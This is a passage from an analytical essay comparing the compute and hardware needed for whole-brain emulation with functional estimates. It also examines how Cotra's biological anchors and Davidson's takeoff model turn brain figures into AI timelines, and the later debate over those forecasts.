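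The size of a successful network does not show how much computation the job requires, either. Training found one network that worked, and a method designed around the structure of dendrites might need far fewer operations. The comparison also depends on what the network replaces. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, discuss a study by Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan, and suggest that artificial neural networks could make large simulations of brain circuits more efficient. Used this way, a network saves a modeller from solving the equations of a very detailed neuron.

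The gap also depends on how accurately a model must reproduce a neuron's output. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, an article on what dendrites contribute to computation, describes a 2003 study in which Poirazi and Mel predicted a pyramidal neuron's output with a two-layer network, with one layer for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Earlier studies like this one tried to match the neuron's average firing rate, which is much easier than matching the timing of each spike. If average rates carry most of what the brain needs for a task, two layers might be enough for a functional estimate, even if an emulation needs more.

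A two-layer model needn't take much computation. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, simulations suggest that one type of human neuron can produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes (surges of voltage within its dendrites) at the same time. If a model had 25 dendritic units for every neuron in the brain and used 10 FLOP per unit every millisecond, the units would need about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s in total, roughly the same as the entire event-driven model with point neurons.

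The review also describes a dendrite that responds to either of two inputs but not to both together. A unit that only adds up its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold can't do this, so the result is good evidence that point neurons leave something out. But a computer can perform the same operation in a few steps, so the result gives little reason to think that simulating the missing part would take much computing power.

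Later chapters of Beniaguev's thesis use the trained network to find ways of making a single neuron perform chosen functions. This suggests that neurons can do more than simple models allow, but the brain may not use all of that capability. Matching human performance might therefore need less computation than simulating the most complicated behaviour neurons can produce.

### Doing the task in another way

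All of the reductions from 1.4 × 10^19 to 10^15 FLOP/s are possible in a machine that still uses the brain's methods. Finding out how much computing power a different method would save requires other evidence, and Kurzweil used some such evidence for his lower figure. He followed what Carlsmith calls the functional method, which takes the computing power machines need to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain.

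One of Kurzweil's examples came from Moravec, who studied the part of the retina that processes images. This tissue detects edges and movement about ten million times a second, and Moravec thought a computer would need around 100 instructions to match each detection, or 10^9 instructions per second in total. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that part of the retina, which gives about 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Kurzweil got a similar result from software that located sounds using about 10^11 calculations per second, a job he thought took at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons. A simulation of part of the cerebellum gave him 10^15 for the whole brain, and he used 10^16 to be cautious.

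The programs for vision and hearing could use any method that worked. If another method needed far less computing power than the brain's own, estimates based on these programs should be well below the total for a simplified copy of the brain. They are at most about 40 times lower, and the ranges of the two approaches overlap.

That comparison isn't very informative because scaling up by mass or number of neurons assumes that the rest of the brain does similar work. Carlsmith relies less on functional estimates for this reason, and because researchers don't know exactly what the visual cortex does or how much computation it would take to fully reproduce what the retina or the visual cortex does. Some estimates based on deep network models of retinal neurons are higher, but he considers them even weaker evidence. He also warns that the experts he interviewed may have been unusually sympathetic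 to low figures.

A machine could also need less computation by doing fewer things than a brain does. The 2026 memo argues that much of the brain's activity serves purposes other than abstract thought. For example, a program that writes software doesn't need to keep a body upright, but the mechanistic method still counts the synapses that help with balance. If a task depended on a tenth of the brain's synapses, a machine built only for that task could run on about 10^14 FLOP/s, even if it copied the brain's method for doing the task.

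## What the operations cost on real hardware

Dividing the FLOP/s a task needs by a chip's rated speed gives the number of chips needed only if the chips can reach that speed on that task. Current AI chips come much closer to their rated speed on dense neural networks, which multiply full grids of numbers, than on spiking simulations, which work on numbers scattered across memory. An emulation that needs 14,000 times as many FLOP/s as an AI system may therefore need far more than 14,000 times as many chips.

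### One chip with two speeds

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that many AI companies use, has two kinds of arithmetic unit. The general-purpose units do up to 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The matrix units, which can only multiply blocks of numbers and add up the results, do about 10^15 FLOP/s, 15 times as many.

| Calculation | FLOP/s | H100s at the general-purpose rate | H100s at the matrix rate |
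|---|---|---|---|
| Clock-driven emulation | 1.4 × 10^19 | 209,000 | 14,000 |
| Event-driven emulation | 3.2 × 10^17 | 4,800 | 320 |
| Functional estimate | 10^15 | 15 | 1 |

A matrix unit is fast because it does a lot of arithmetic on each number it loads. Multiplying two blocks of 16 by 16 numbers takes 8,192 FLOP, or 16 for every number in the blocks. A spiking simulation offers few chances to reuse numbers this way. Each neuron receives signals from about 2,000 of the 86 billion others, so a full grid of possible connections would have more than 40 million empty entries for every synapse. At one spike per second, only one synapse in 10,000 is active in any 0.1-millisecond step. A matrix unit would spend almost all its time multiplying by zero. A clock-driven program does update every synapse in every step, but each update is a separate small calculation.

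The 2026 memo therefore rules out matrix units for brain simulation. If the emulation has to use the general-purpose units and the AI system can use the matrix units, the emulation needs 209,000 chips, compared with one for the AI system.

The matrix rate is also for 16-bit numbers, while the general-purpose rate is for 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the general-purpose units run about twice as fast, and the clock-driven emulation needs roughly 108,000 chips. Neural networks usually tolerate the lower precision, but a brain simulation may not. A 16-bit number holds about three decimal digits, so adding 0.0001 to 1 still gives 1. A synapse that takes a second to recover from heavy use changes by less than 0.0001 in each 0.1-millisecond step, so in 16 bits it might never recover. An event-driven program avoids this by calculating the whole recovery at once, but voltages close to the firing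 threshold and the slow changes involved in learning still need more digits.

These differences affect claims about what existing machines could run. Zanichelli and colleagues compare their count with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI, which they put at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. That figure is the matrix rate, and at that rate a clock-driven emulation would take about a seventh of the cluster. The general-purpose units in 100,000 H100s supply only 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 32 bits, less than half of what the emulation needs, and about 1.3 × 10^19 at 16 bits, still slightly too little. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that real programs may run much more slowly than theoretical speeds suggest.

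### Getting data to the arithmetic units

A clock-driven emulation would fall far short of even the general-purpose rate, because the chip can't read its memory fast enough. An H100 reads about 3 × 10^12 bytes per second. A program must do about 22 FLOP for each byte it reads to keep the general-purpose units busy, and more than 300 to keep the matrix units busy. In the memo's calculation, updating a synapse takes 8 FLOP on 16 bytes, or half a FLOP per byte, so the general-purpose units would be idle about 98 per cent of the time.

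Reading 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second requires 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second, the full memory bandwidth of nine million H100s. Even if careful programming reduced this traffic tenfold, the emulation would need 900,000 chips for bandwidth, more than four times as many as it needs for arithmetic.

Dense networks avoid this bandwidth limit by reusing data. A language model serving several hundred users at once can read each weight once and apply it to everyone's text. With only one user, it would do about one FLOP per byte and be nearly as short of bandwidth as the emulation. At that ratio, a system doing 10^15 FLOP/s would need the bandwidth of about 330 H100s. The functional estimate's figure of one chip therefore assumes that many copies run together and share memory reads. Copies of an emulation could share far less, because the state of each synapse depends on that copy's recent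 activity.

Event-driven simulation greatly reduces an emulation's memory traffic. The memo allows 64 bytes for each spike that reaches a synapse, which at one spike per second comes to 1.1 × 10^16 bytes per second, or the rated bandwidth of about 3,600 chips. However, the synapses that need updating are scattered across memory. A GPU fetches memory in blocks, so a program that needs only one item from each block wastes the rest. The memo estimates that such a program would use 10 to 30 per cent of the rated bandwidth, which raises the requirement to between 12,000 and 36,000 chips. At three spikes per second, it would be between 36,000 and 109,000. The memo concludes that bandwidth no longer limits the event-driven case, but its own inputs don't settle whether that is true.

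Spikes also have to travel between chips, and all the chips must finish a time step and exchange spikes before any of them can start the next. In real time, a 0.1-millisecond step allows 100 microseconds for both the computation and the exchange. By the memo's calculation, 20,000 H100s would take about 11 microseconds per step to solve the neurons' equations at 16-bit precision, which leaves most of the step for communication. At ten times real-time speed, however, each step would have to finish in ten microseconds, which is too short for the equations alone. Wang and Aimone (2024) say in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that in large simulations, communication through synapses quickly takes more resources than updating the neurons.

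Progress in hardware has made these problems worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak speed of chips has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, those rates multiply peak speed by about 240, but memory bandwidth by only about ten and bandwidth between chips by about five. Forecasts of when emulation will become affordable are therefore likely to be too early if they rely on the trend in FLOP/s.

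### Memory as the limit

The chips must also hold the whole model. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the synapses takes about 34,000 chips, however fast they compute. The neurons add little because there are far fewer of them.

Event-driven simulation cuts the number of chips needed for arithmetic 44-fold, from 209,000 to 4,800, but storing the synapses still takes 34,000 chips. Counting only arithmetic and storage, the machine therefore becomes only about six times smaller.

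The memo estimates that an event-driven emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s, and its main text uses 20,000. According to its appendix, including learning doubles the data to 32 bytes per synapse, or about 5 petabytes. Storing much of this in 16-bit numbers reduces it to about 3.5 petabytes, which takes roughly 40,000 chips. The memo reaches 20,000 or 10,000 by assuming that the builders prune the model by deleting its weakest synapses.

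Pruning would remove 50 to 90 per cent of all synapses, and according to the memo, nobody has validated it for detailed brain simulations. It is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a minimal brain emulation, which requires a wiring diagram accurate to the individual synapse. For such an emulation, 40,000 chips is the better estimate. Even that could be too low, since keeping the learning-related quantities at 32 bits would raise the memory needed to about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips.

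Simpler synapses, each with only a fixed 16-bit weight and a 32-bit address for the receiving neuron, would take one petabyte of memory, or about 13,000 chips. El Capitan, a supercomputer with 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, could hold the larger 2.7-petabyte model. Its rated speed of 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s is about five times what the event-driven count requires, but only an eighth of what the clock-driven count requires.

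Carlsmith's functional estimate doesn't include a memory requirement. A system that stored one 16-bit number for each of the brain's synapses would need 340 terabytes of memory, or more than 4,000 H100s, even if a single H100 could do all its arithmetic. One H100 could hold at most 40 billion such numbers, or about one for every 4,000 synapses.

### What large simulations have measured

Actual runs provide a check on these calculations. In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. They divided the brain into three-millimetre cubes and used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each cube and the likelihood of connections between cubes. Simulating one second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired seven times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second.

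The model used time steps of one millisecond, and its equations take roughly 30 FLOP per neuron per step, plus two for each spike that reaches a synapse. At seven spikes per second, running it in real time should take about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The GPUs were rated at a combined 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 40 times as much, but they ran the model 65 times slower than real time. Running it in real time would therefore have taken a rated capacity about 2,500 times the amount calculated from its operations.

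Measurements made during the run gave similar results. Each GPU was rated at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, but reached less than 2 per cent of this when calculating the currents into its neurons and about 0.03 per cent when adding up incoming spikes. Lu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to scattered memory access. They also found that memory determined how many neurons they could put on each GPU.

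Some of the delay came from the brain's uneven wiring. In a test with a smaller network, the slowest GPU took 1.6 times as long as the average one, and the others had to wait for it. An artificial network in which each cube was connected to only two neighbours ran much faster, but an emulation can't simplify its wiring this way because it has to keep the brain's real connections.

Wang and Aimone write that this run covered about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine (10^18 FLOP/s). They suggest that today's largest supercomputers are therefore in the right range for modelling every synapse. By their own estimate of 10^15 synapses in the brain, however, the run covered closer to a twentieth. Their comparison also covers the model's size but not its speed. At the same efficiency, running 170 trillion of these simple synapses in real time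 would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s of rated capacity, twice the clock-driven count for a much more detailed model.

Rated speed doesn't even reliably show which of two chips is faster. *Constructive community race* (2025) compares simulators that all run the same model of a small patch of cortex. It reports that the model ran faster on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a card sold for video games, than on the V100, a far more expensive GPU.

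Other large simulations have also run much slower than real time. Lu and colleagues list a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, which took 416 seconds to simulate one second on all 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer. The 2025 simulation of mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer had far fewer neurons but modelled each in more detail, using many compartments. It had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the Allen Institute. The human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons and 6,500 times as many synapses.

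None of these simulations has performed tasks the way a brain does. The published images of the simulated mouse cortex show it at rest. Lu and colleagues did try a task in which a volunteer viewed and rated 18 pleasant pictures. They adjusted the model to fit scans of the volunteer's brain, fed it signals derived from three brain regions, and used its activity to predict the ratings. The predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.66. But the model never received the pictures, and a separate statistical model, fitted to the volunteer's own brain activity, turned the simulated activity into a rating. The result shows some resemblance between the simulated activity and the scans, but doesn't show that the simulation could judge a picture.

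A larger computer won't necessarily make brain emulation possible. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that researchers at Jülich in Germany have shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a spiking network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. It quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex as saying that even if simulations reach the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

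### Chips designed for spikes

These comparisons favour dense networks partly because engineers designed the chips for them. A proponent of emulation could fairly object that a poor result on an H100 reflects the chip's design as much as the demands of emulating a brain. For example, an event-driven emulation spread over 34,000 H100s would need only about 14 per cent of their general-purpose capacity and none of their matrix units. Its builders would be paying for mostly unused arithmetic hardware to get the memory attached to it.

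The software is also immature. Zanichelli and colleagues note that AI developers have spent a decade learning to spread work over many chips, while neuroscientists have only recently begun to use GPUs at scale. Simulations on the K computer show how much software improvements can help. According to the survey by Lu and colleagues, a 2014 simulation had 11.1 trillion synapses and took 2,481 seconds per simulated second. A 2019 simulation on the same machine had 24.5 trillion synapses, used fewer nodes and took 322 seconds. The later simulation used about 22 times less machine time per synapse, although part of the improvement may come from differences between the models.

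Neuromorphic chips, which are designed to run spiking networks, are typically event-driven and keep memory close to the arithmetic. One of the largest such systems, Intel's Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 of these systems for the neurons, but about 1,300 for the synapses. Wang and Aimone, who work at Sandia, think that more detailed brain simulations may have to move from GPUs to neuromorphic hardware. They also expect that, with learning and dendrites added, neurons could eventually take more computation to simulate than synapses.

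A more recent design stores and processes data in a single array of memory cells, so the data hardly have to move. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reports that the chip's developers claim a speed up to 478 times that of the A100, the predecessor of the H100. If that advantage carried over to a whole brain, it would make up for much of the capacity GPUs waste. But the figure is the team's own and describes the best case. Greater speed also wouldn't reduce the number of synapses the hardware has to hold, and in a chip of this kind, a larger brain model needs more memory cells.

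Specialised chips that calculate inside their memory could also make AI systems cheaper to run, because multiplying stored weights by incoming signals is the main operation in a dense network too. Better hardware for emulation would reduce the gap only if it helped emulation more than it helped dense networks.

### Which comparisons of FLOP counts hold up

The run by Lu and colleagues shows that comparing an emulation's FLOP count with a supercomputer's rated speed is a poor way to judge whether the machine could run the emulation in real time.

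FLOP counts also don't reliably show which part of an emulation takes the most time. In the same run, a FLOP used to add up spikes took at least 50 times as long as one used to calculate a neuron's currents. The five-compartment neurons account for 95 per cent of the operations in the event-driven count, but on a GPU the synapses could still take most of the time. Extra arithmetic on data that the chip has already loaded may take almost no extra time, while storing one more quantity per synapse requires a larger machine.

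The comparison between a detailed emulation and a dense network is more reliable, at least in showing that the emulation needs more computing power. A clock-driven emulation needs 14,000 times the FLOP/s of the dense network, and on current chips the ratio in hardware is even larger. An event-driven emulation needs 320 times the FLOP/s, but about 34,000 times as many chips if the dense network fits on one H100. Hardware with no penalty for scattered data would bring the hardware ratios back towards 14,000 and 320, so the emulation would still need far more hardware.

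That conclusion depends on the AI system being compact. If it had to store a 16-bit number for every synapse in the brain, it would need more than 4,000 chips for memory alone, and the event-driven emulation would need only about eight times as many. The 20-fold gap between the functional estimate and an event-driven model with point neurons doesn't even show which system would need more hardware, because the two kinds of arithmetic unit on a single H100 differ in speed by almost as much.

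## How forecasting models use brain figures

The simplest way to turn a brain figure into a date is to wait for hardware to catch up. A forecaster picks a figure for the brain, decides how much someone would pay for a computer, and extends the trend in prices until that sum buys a fast enough machine. If the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every T years, the wait in years is

T × log10(B / A)

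where B is the brain figure and A is what the money buys today. Moravec and Kurzweil both forecast AI in roughly this way.

At the prices Carlsmith gave for 2020, and counting an instruction as a FLOP, a single $10,000 V100 already matched Moravec's figure of 10^14 for the brain, and about $1 million worth of V100s matched Kurzweil's 10^16. Yet nobody had human-level AI. The method includes the computing power needed to run a human-level program but not the work of finding that program. In machine learning, much of that work is also computation, because engineers find the program by training a network. Later forecasters therefore used the brain figure to estimate training compute.

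### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known of these forecasts is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra used six biological anchors to estimate when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. A biological anchor is a quantity taken from biology that a forecaster uses to guess how much computation advanced AI will need.

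Ajeya Cotra estimated the brain's computing power at 10^15 FLOP/s, as Carlsmith did, but assumed that a transformative model would need 10^16. She added the factor of ten because the network designs available in 2020 may have been less efficient than the brain. Strictly, her unit is FLOP per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model's subjective second is the time it takes to read three or four words.

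For the anchors based on neural networks, she calculated training compute as

F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the network. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

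Cotra estimated P from F. An ordinary network does 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and she thought a transformative model would need to run 0.1 to 10 times a second. That range covers the firing rates of synapses, the speed of human speech and typical reaction times. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. In one worked example, the number of training examples is 1,700 × P^0.8, which for a transformative model is about 6.5 × 10^14, or about two per parameter.

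The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately. But she thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, which the standard training algorithm can't do. Training might therefore have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning. Evolution selected animals for this ability over generations that lasted months or years, and it might take as long to tell which of two models was the better learner.

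She also saw ways to shorten the horizon. Human supervisors could reward steps they expect to help later. Developers could train a model on short pieces of reasoning and then chain the pieces together, and some skills, such as arithmetic, might carry over from small problems to large ones. She therefore divided the possible horizons into three ranges, each covering three orders of magnitude, and gave the most weight to the middle one.

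| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with examples lasting years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
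| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

These medians and weights come from Cotra's report. Some summaries differ. One by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the three neural-network anchors 15, 30 and 20 per cent. With a central value for each input, the formula gives 2 × 10^32, 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^38 FLOP for the three horizons. Cotra combined probability distributions instead, and her medians are between 2 and 20 times lower.

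The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, raising the median to about 10^27 FLOP, partly because machine learning needs far more experience than people do. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and the game-playing system AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of a single video game. Cotra then reduced the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford, which raised the median again, to 10^28 FLOP. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million to train. She reasoned that if a little more computation had been enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one.

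The genome anchor assumes that a compact set of instructions could generate a large, capable network, as DNA does for the brain. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so a model with that many parameters would do more than ten million FLOP per parameter per second, which would make it very different from existing networks. Cotra also doubted the anchor because it implied that a model smaller than a mouse's brain could have been trained, for under $3 million, to pick up new video games as quickly as a person. Several groups had tried to build models that learn how to learn, and none had come close.

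For the evolution anchor, Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm whose nervous system performs 10^4 FLOP/s. She assumed that 10^21 such animals were alive at a time over 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP.

### From training compute to a date

*Draft report on AI timelines* calculates a single figure for the computation a developer could afford in each year by multiplying the FLOP a dollar buys by the dollars available. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of Cotra's distribution that falls below that year's figure.

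The forecast date depends on three trends. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Cotra also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a limit of 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP.

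The medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, shows how these combine. In 2020, on a generous estimate, a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP, so the computation would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. If algorithmic efficiency and the FLOP a dollar buys each double every two and a half years, the cost halves every 15 months. It falls to $200 billion, roughly 1 per cent of US GDP in 2020, after about 26 years, in 2046.

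The full model gave similar dates, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030 and 78 per cent by 2100. Other settings she thought defensible produced very different results. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities by 2036 as 2 per cent with conservative inputs, 18 per cent with her best guesses and 45 per cent with aggressive inputs.

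### Replacing 10^15 with 10^18

A higher brain figure raises Cotra's three neural-network anchors more than proportionally. If a forecaster used 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain, the model would do a thousand times as much computation per subjective second. It would also have a thousand times as many parameters, so it would need about 250 times as many examples. The extra computation and examples would together raise the three anchors by a factor of about 250,000.

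| Anchor | Training FLOP with 10^15 | Training FLOP with 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^36 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^36 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 7.5 × 10^39 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2.5 × 10^43 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^41 to 10^44 |

The lifetime row leaves out Cotra's correction for amounts that companies could already afford, which would matter much less at the higher figure. The genome anchor rises only a thousandfold because its number of parameters is fixed. The evolution anchor depends on why the brain figure is higher. Cotra allows a nematode roughly one FLOP per second for each of its 7,500 synapses. If every synapse in every animal needed a thousand times more computation, the anchor would rise to 10^44. If the extra computation came from something peculiar to human neurons, the anchor would stay near 10^41.

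In the example above, a 250,000-fold increase means the cost must halve 18 more times, which moves the date from 2046 to about 2068. This error of about 22 years is larger than the 11 to 19 years that the same confusion causes in a forecast based on hardware alone.

Using the emulation estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s in Cotra's formula makes sense only if matching human performance takes that much computing power. Cotra allowed for that possibility, since she put the uncertainty in the size of a transformative model at about three orders of magnitude in each direction. But her formula gives the computation needed to train a network from scratch, whereas the builders of an emulation would set its parameters from measurements of a brain. A forecaster who takes 10^18 from the emulation literature therefore gets a date for training an emulation from scratch, which nobody plans to do.

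### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model builds on Cotra's. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model estimates the training requirement in the same way but adds the effect of AI on AI research. Davidson divided research on software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to automate all of them than to automate the first 20 per cent. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. As AI systems take over more tasks, research on algorithms and chips speeds up, so the effective compute needed to automate the remaining tasks is available sooner.

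*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. The forecast date is also less sensitive to the brain figure when AI speeds up research. Each further order of magnitude of computing power then takes less time to reach, so overestimating the requirement adds fewer years to the forecast.

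### Emulation as an upper bound

Some writers use the emulation requirement as an upper bound on the functional estimate. If an emulation running at X FLOP/s could do everything a person can do, then X FLOP/s is enough for human-level performance, and a more efficient program might need less.

Kurzweil nearly made this argument when he used his emulation figure as the upper end of his range for the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's mechanistic method applies the same logic to a simpler model.

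Using the computing power needed for brain emulation as a ceiling is logically sound, but it assumes that the emulation works. If a network of simple spiking neurons behaves like a brain, the ceiling is between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP/s. If an emulation has to include the shapes of proteins, the ceiling is around 10^27 FLOP/s. Until someone knows which level of detail is enough, the lower figures can't be relied on as ceilings, and the higher ones are so far beyond what any existing computer can do that they hardly constrain a forecast.

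An upper limit on the compute needed to run an emulation doesn't give a latest date for emulation either. El Capitan's rated speed already exceeds 10^18 FLOP/s, but nobody has mapped a whole human brain down to its synapses, and researchers haven't faithfully emulated even a worm with 300 neurons. A forecaster who expects emulation to arrive as soon as the hardware is affordable repeats Moravec's mistake. Setting a latest date would also require latest dates for the scanning and the neuroscience, which are much harder to forecast than chip prices.

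The argument is even less informative about training. It shows that a program running on X FLOP/s exists, but not how much computation a training algorithm would need to find that program or an equivalent. Emulating a newborn's brain and simulating its development would give an upper bound of sorts on training computation. At 10^18 FLOP/s, 32 years of simulated life takes 10^27 FLOP, much less than most of Cotra's anchors. But this would require a scan of a newborn's brain and accurate rules for how synapses change, which Cotra's method doesn't need.

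That difference explains why her highest anchor is evolution. She was estimating how much computation it would take to find a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and evolution is a search known to have succeeded. Her report mentions whole brain emulation as a technology that a transformative model might help develop.

Cotra thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. Machine learning had already matched some of evolution's achievements, such as recognising objects, with far less computation. By her estimate, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution. Evolution was also inefficient, since animal populations were larger than the search needed and survival often depended on luck.

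Even so, 10^41 isn't a strict upper bound. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that the figure covers only the animals' nervous systems, and that a programmer would also have to simulate the world they lived in. That could take a lot of computation if intelligence evolved in response to a rich environment. Cotra acknowledged that her count also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the development of ancestors with very few neurons.

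### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, rejected biological forecasts in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.) His main objection was that these forecasts track the wrong quantity. Evolution produced the human brain by trial and error, while researchers can understand a problem and redesign their methods, so the computation evolution used is therefore a poor guide to how much researchers will need. He accepted that a sufficiently detailed simulation of evolution would give an upper bound, but thought the bound was too high to help predict when AGI will arrive.

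He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, which would make the calculation irrelevant. Either way, he expected AI to arrive before Cotra's median date.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the forecast. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he wrote that most of the criticism concerned assumptions about how AI will develop that the report explicitly does not make. He gave his own reading in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra's model estimates when developers could afford a crude, brute-force method. A better method would bring AI earlier, which is consistent with reading the estimated date as a bound.

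This answers part of the objection, but it still assumes that brute force would work. Karnofsky himself gave the main reason for doubt in *Forecasting transformative AI*, noting that developers would have to find a way to give a model an enormous number of attempts at tasks such as scientific research, which might prove prohibitively difficult. He thought the forecast was more likely to be too late than too early, but he did not treat it purely as a bound, and wrote that his own best guesses were similar to its dates.

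About four years later, the blogger Scott Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), arguing that Cotra's approach had done better than its critics expected. He says AI improved largely because developers built enormous data centres, and that better algorithms worked much like a multiplier on computing power, as her model assumed. He doesn't think the change of method that Yudkowsky expected has happened, but he concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050.

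*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this. It cites the models introduced around 2024 that do more computation while answering a question as exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It also argues that if a method produces an estimate based on the nervous systems of nematodes, readers should distrust the method's other estimates, and that averaging them won't help.

Alexander replies to the criticism of individual anchors that the high and low ones roughly cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast date. This shows that the nematode estimate barely distorted the forecast, but it makes the remaining anchor more important, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to that anchor too. Nobody has shown that the computation a brain performs determines how much computation is needed to train a network to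 do the same work. An error in Cotra's estimate of that training requirement would not invalidate her estimates of the rates of progress.

### How the inputs have held up

Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's measurements. Both forecasters' assumptions about spending and the price of computing were close to the measurements, even though Cotra wrote before the boom in data centres. They ignored the growing length of training runs, which added somewhat to the total.

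The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition networks, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because she thought researchers couldn't directly measure their progress towards one. At Epoch AI's rate, the computation needed halves in less than eight months, so even the study's rate would have been much too slow. Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

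Together, these errors explain why effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that Alexander says the models predicted. *Takeoff speeds update*, which revises Davidson's model, puts actual growth at 12-fold and predicted growth at 2.5-fold. Both comparisons depend on Epoch AI's data, so they aren't independent evidence. At 10.7-fold growth, using 10^18 for the brain, a 250,000-fold increase, would delay the forecast by about five years instead of 22. The delay would be longer if spending stopped rising, because part of the growth comes from larger budgets.

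With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives a date of around 2030, compared with 2043 originally. *Takeoff speeds update* gives dates from 2026 to 2035 for automating the whole economy, with a mean of 2030. The earliest date now looks plainly wrong. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. Her original model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. A range of values would have given early dates a higher probability.

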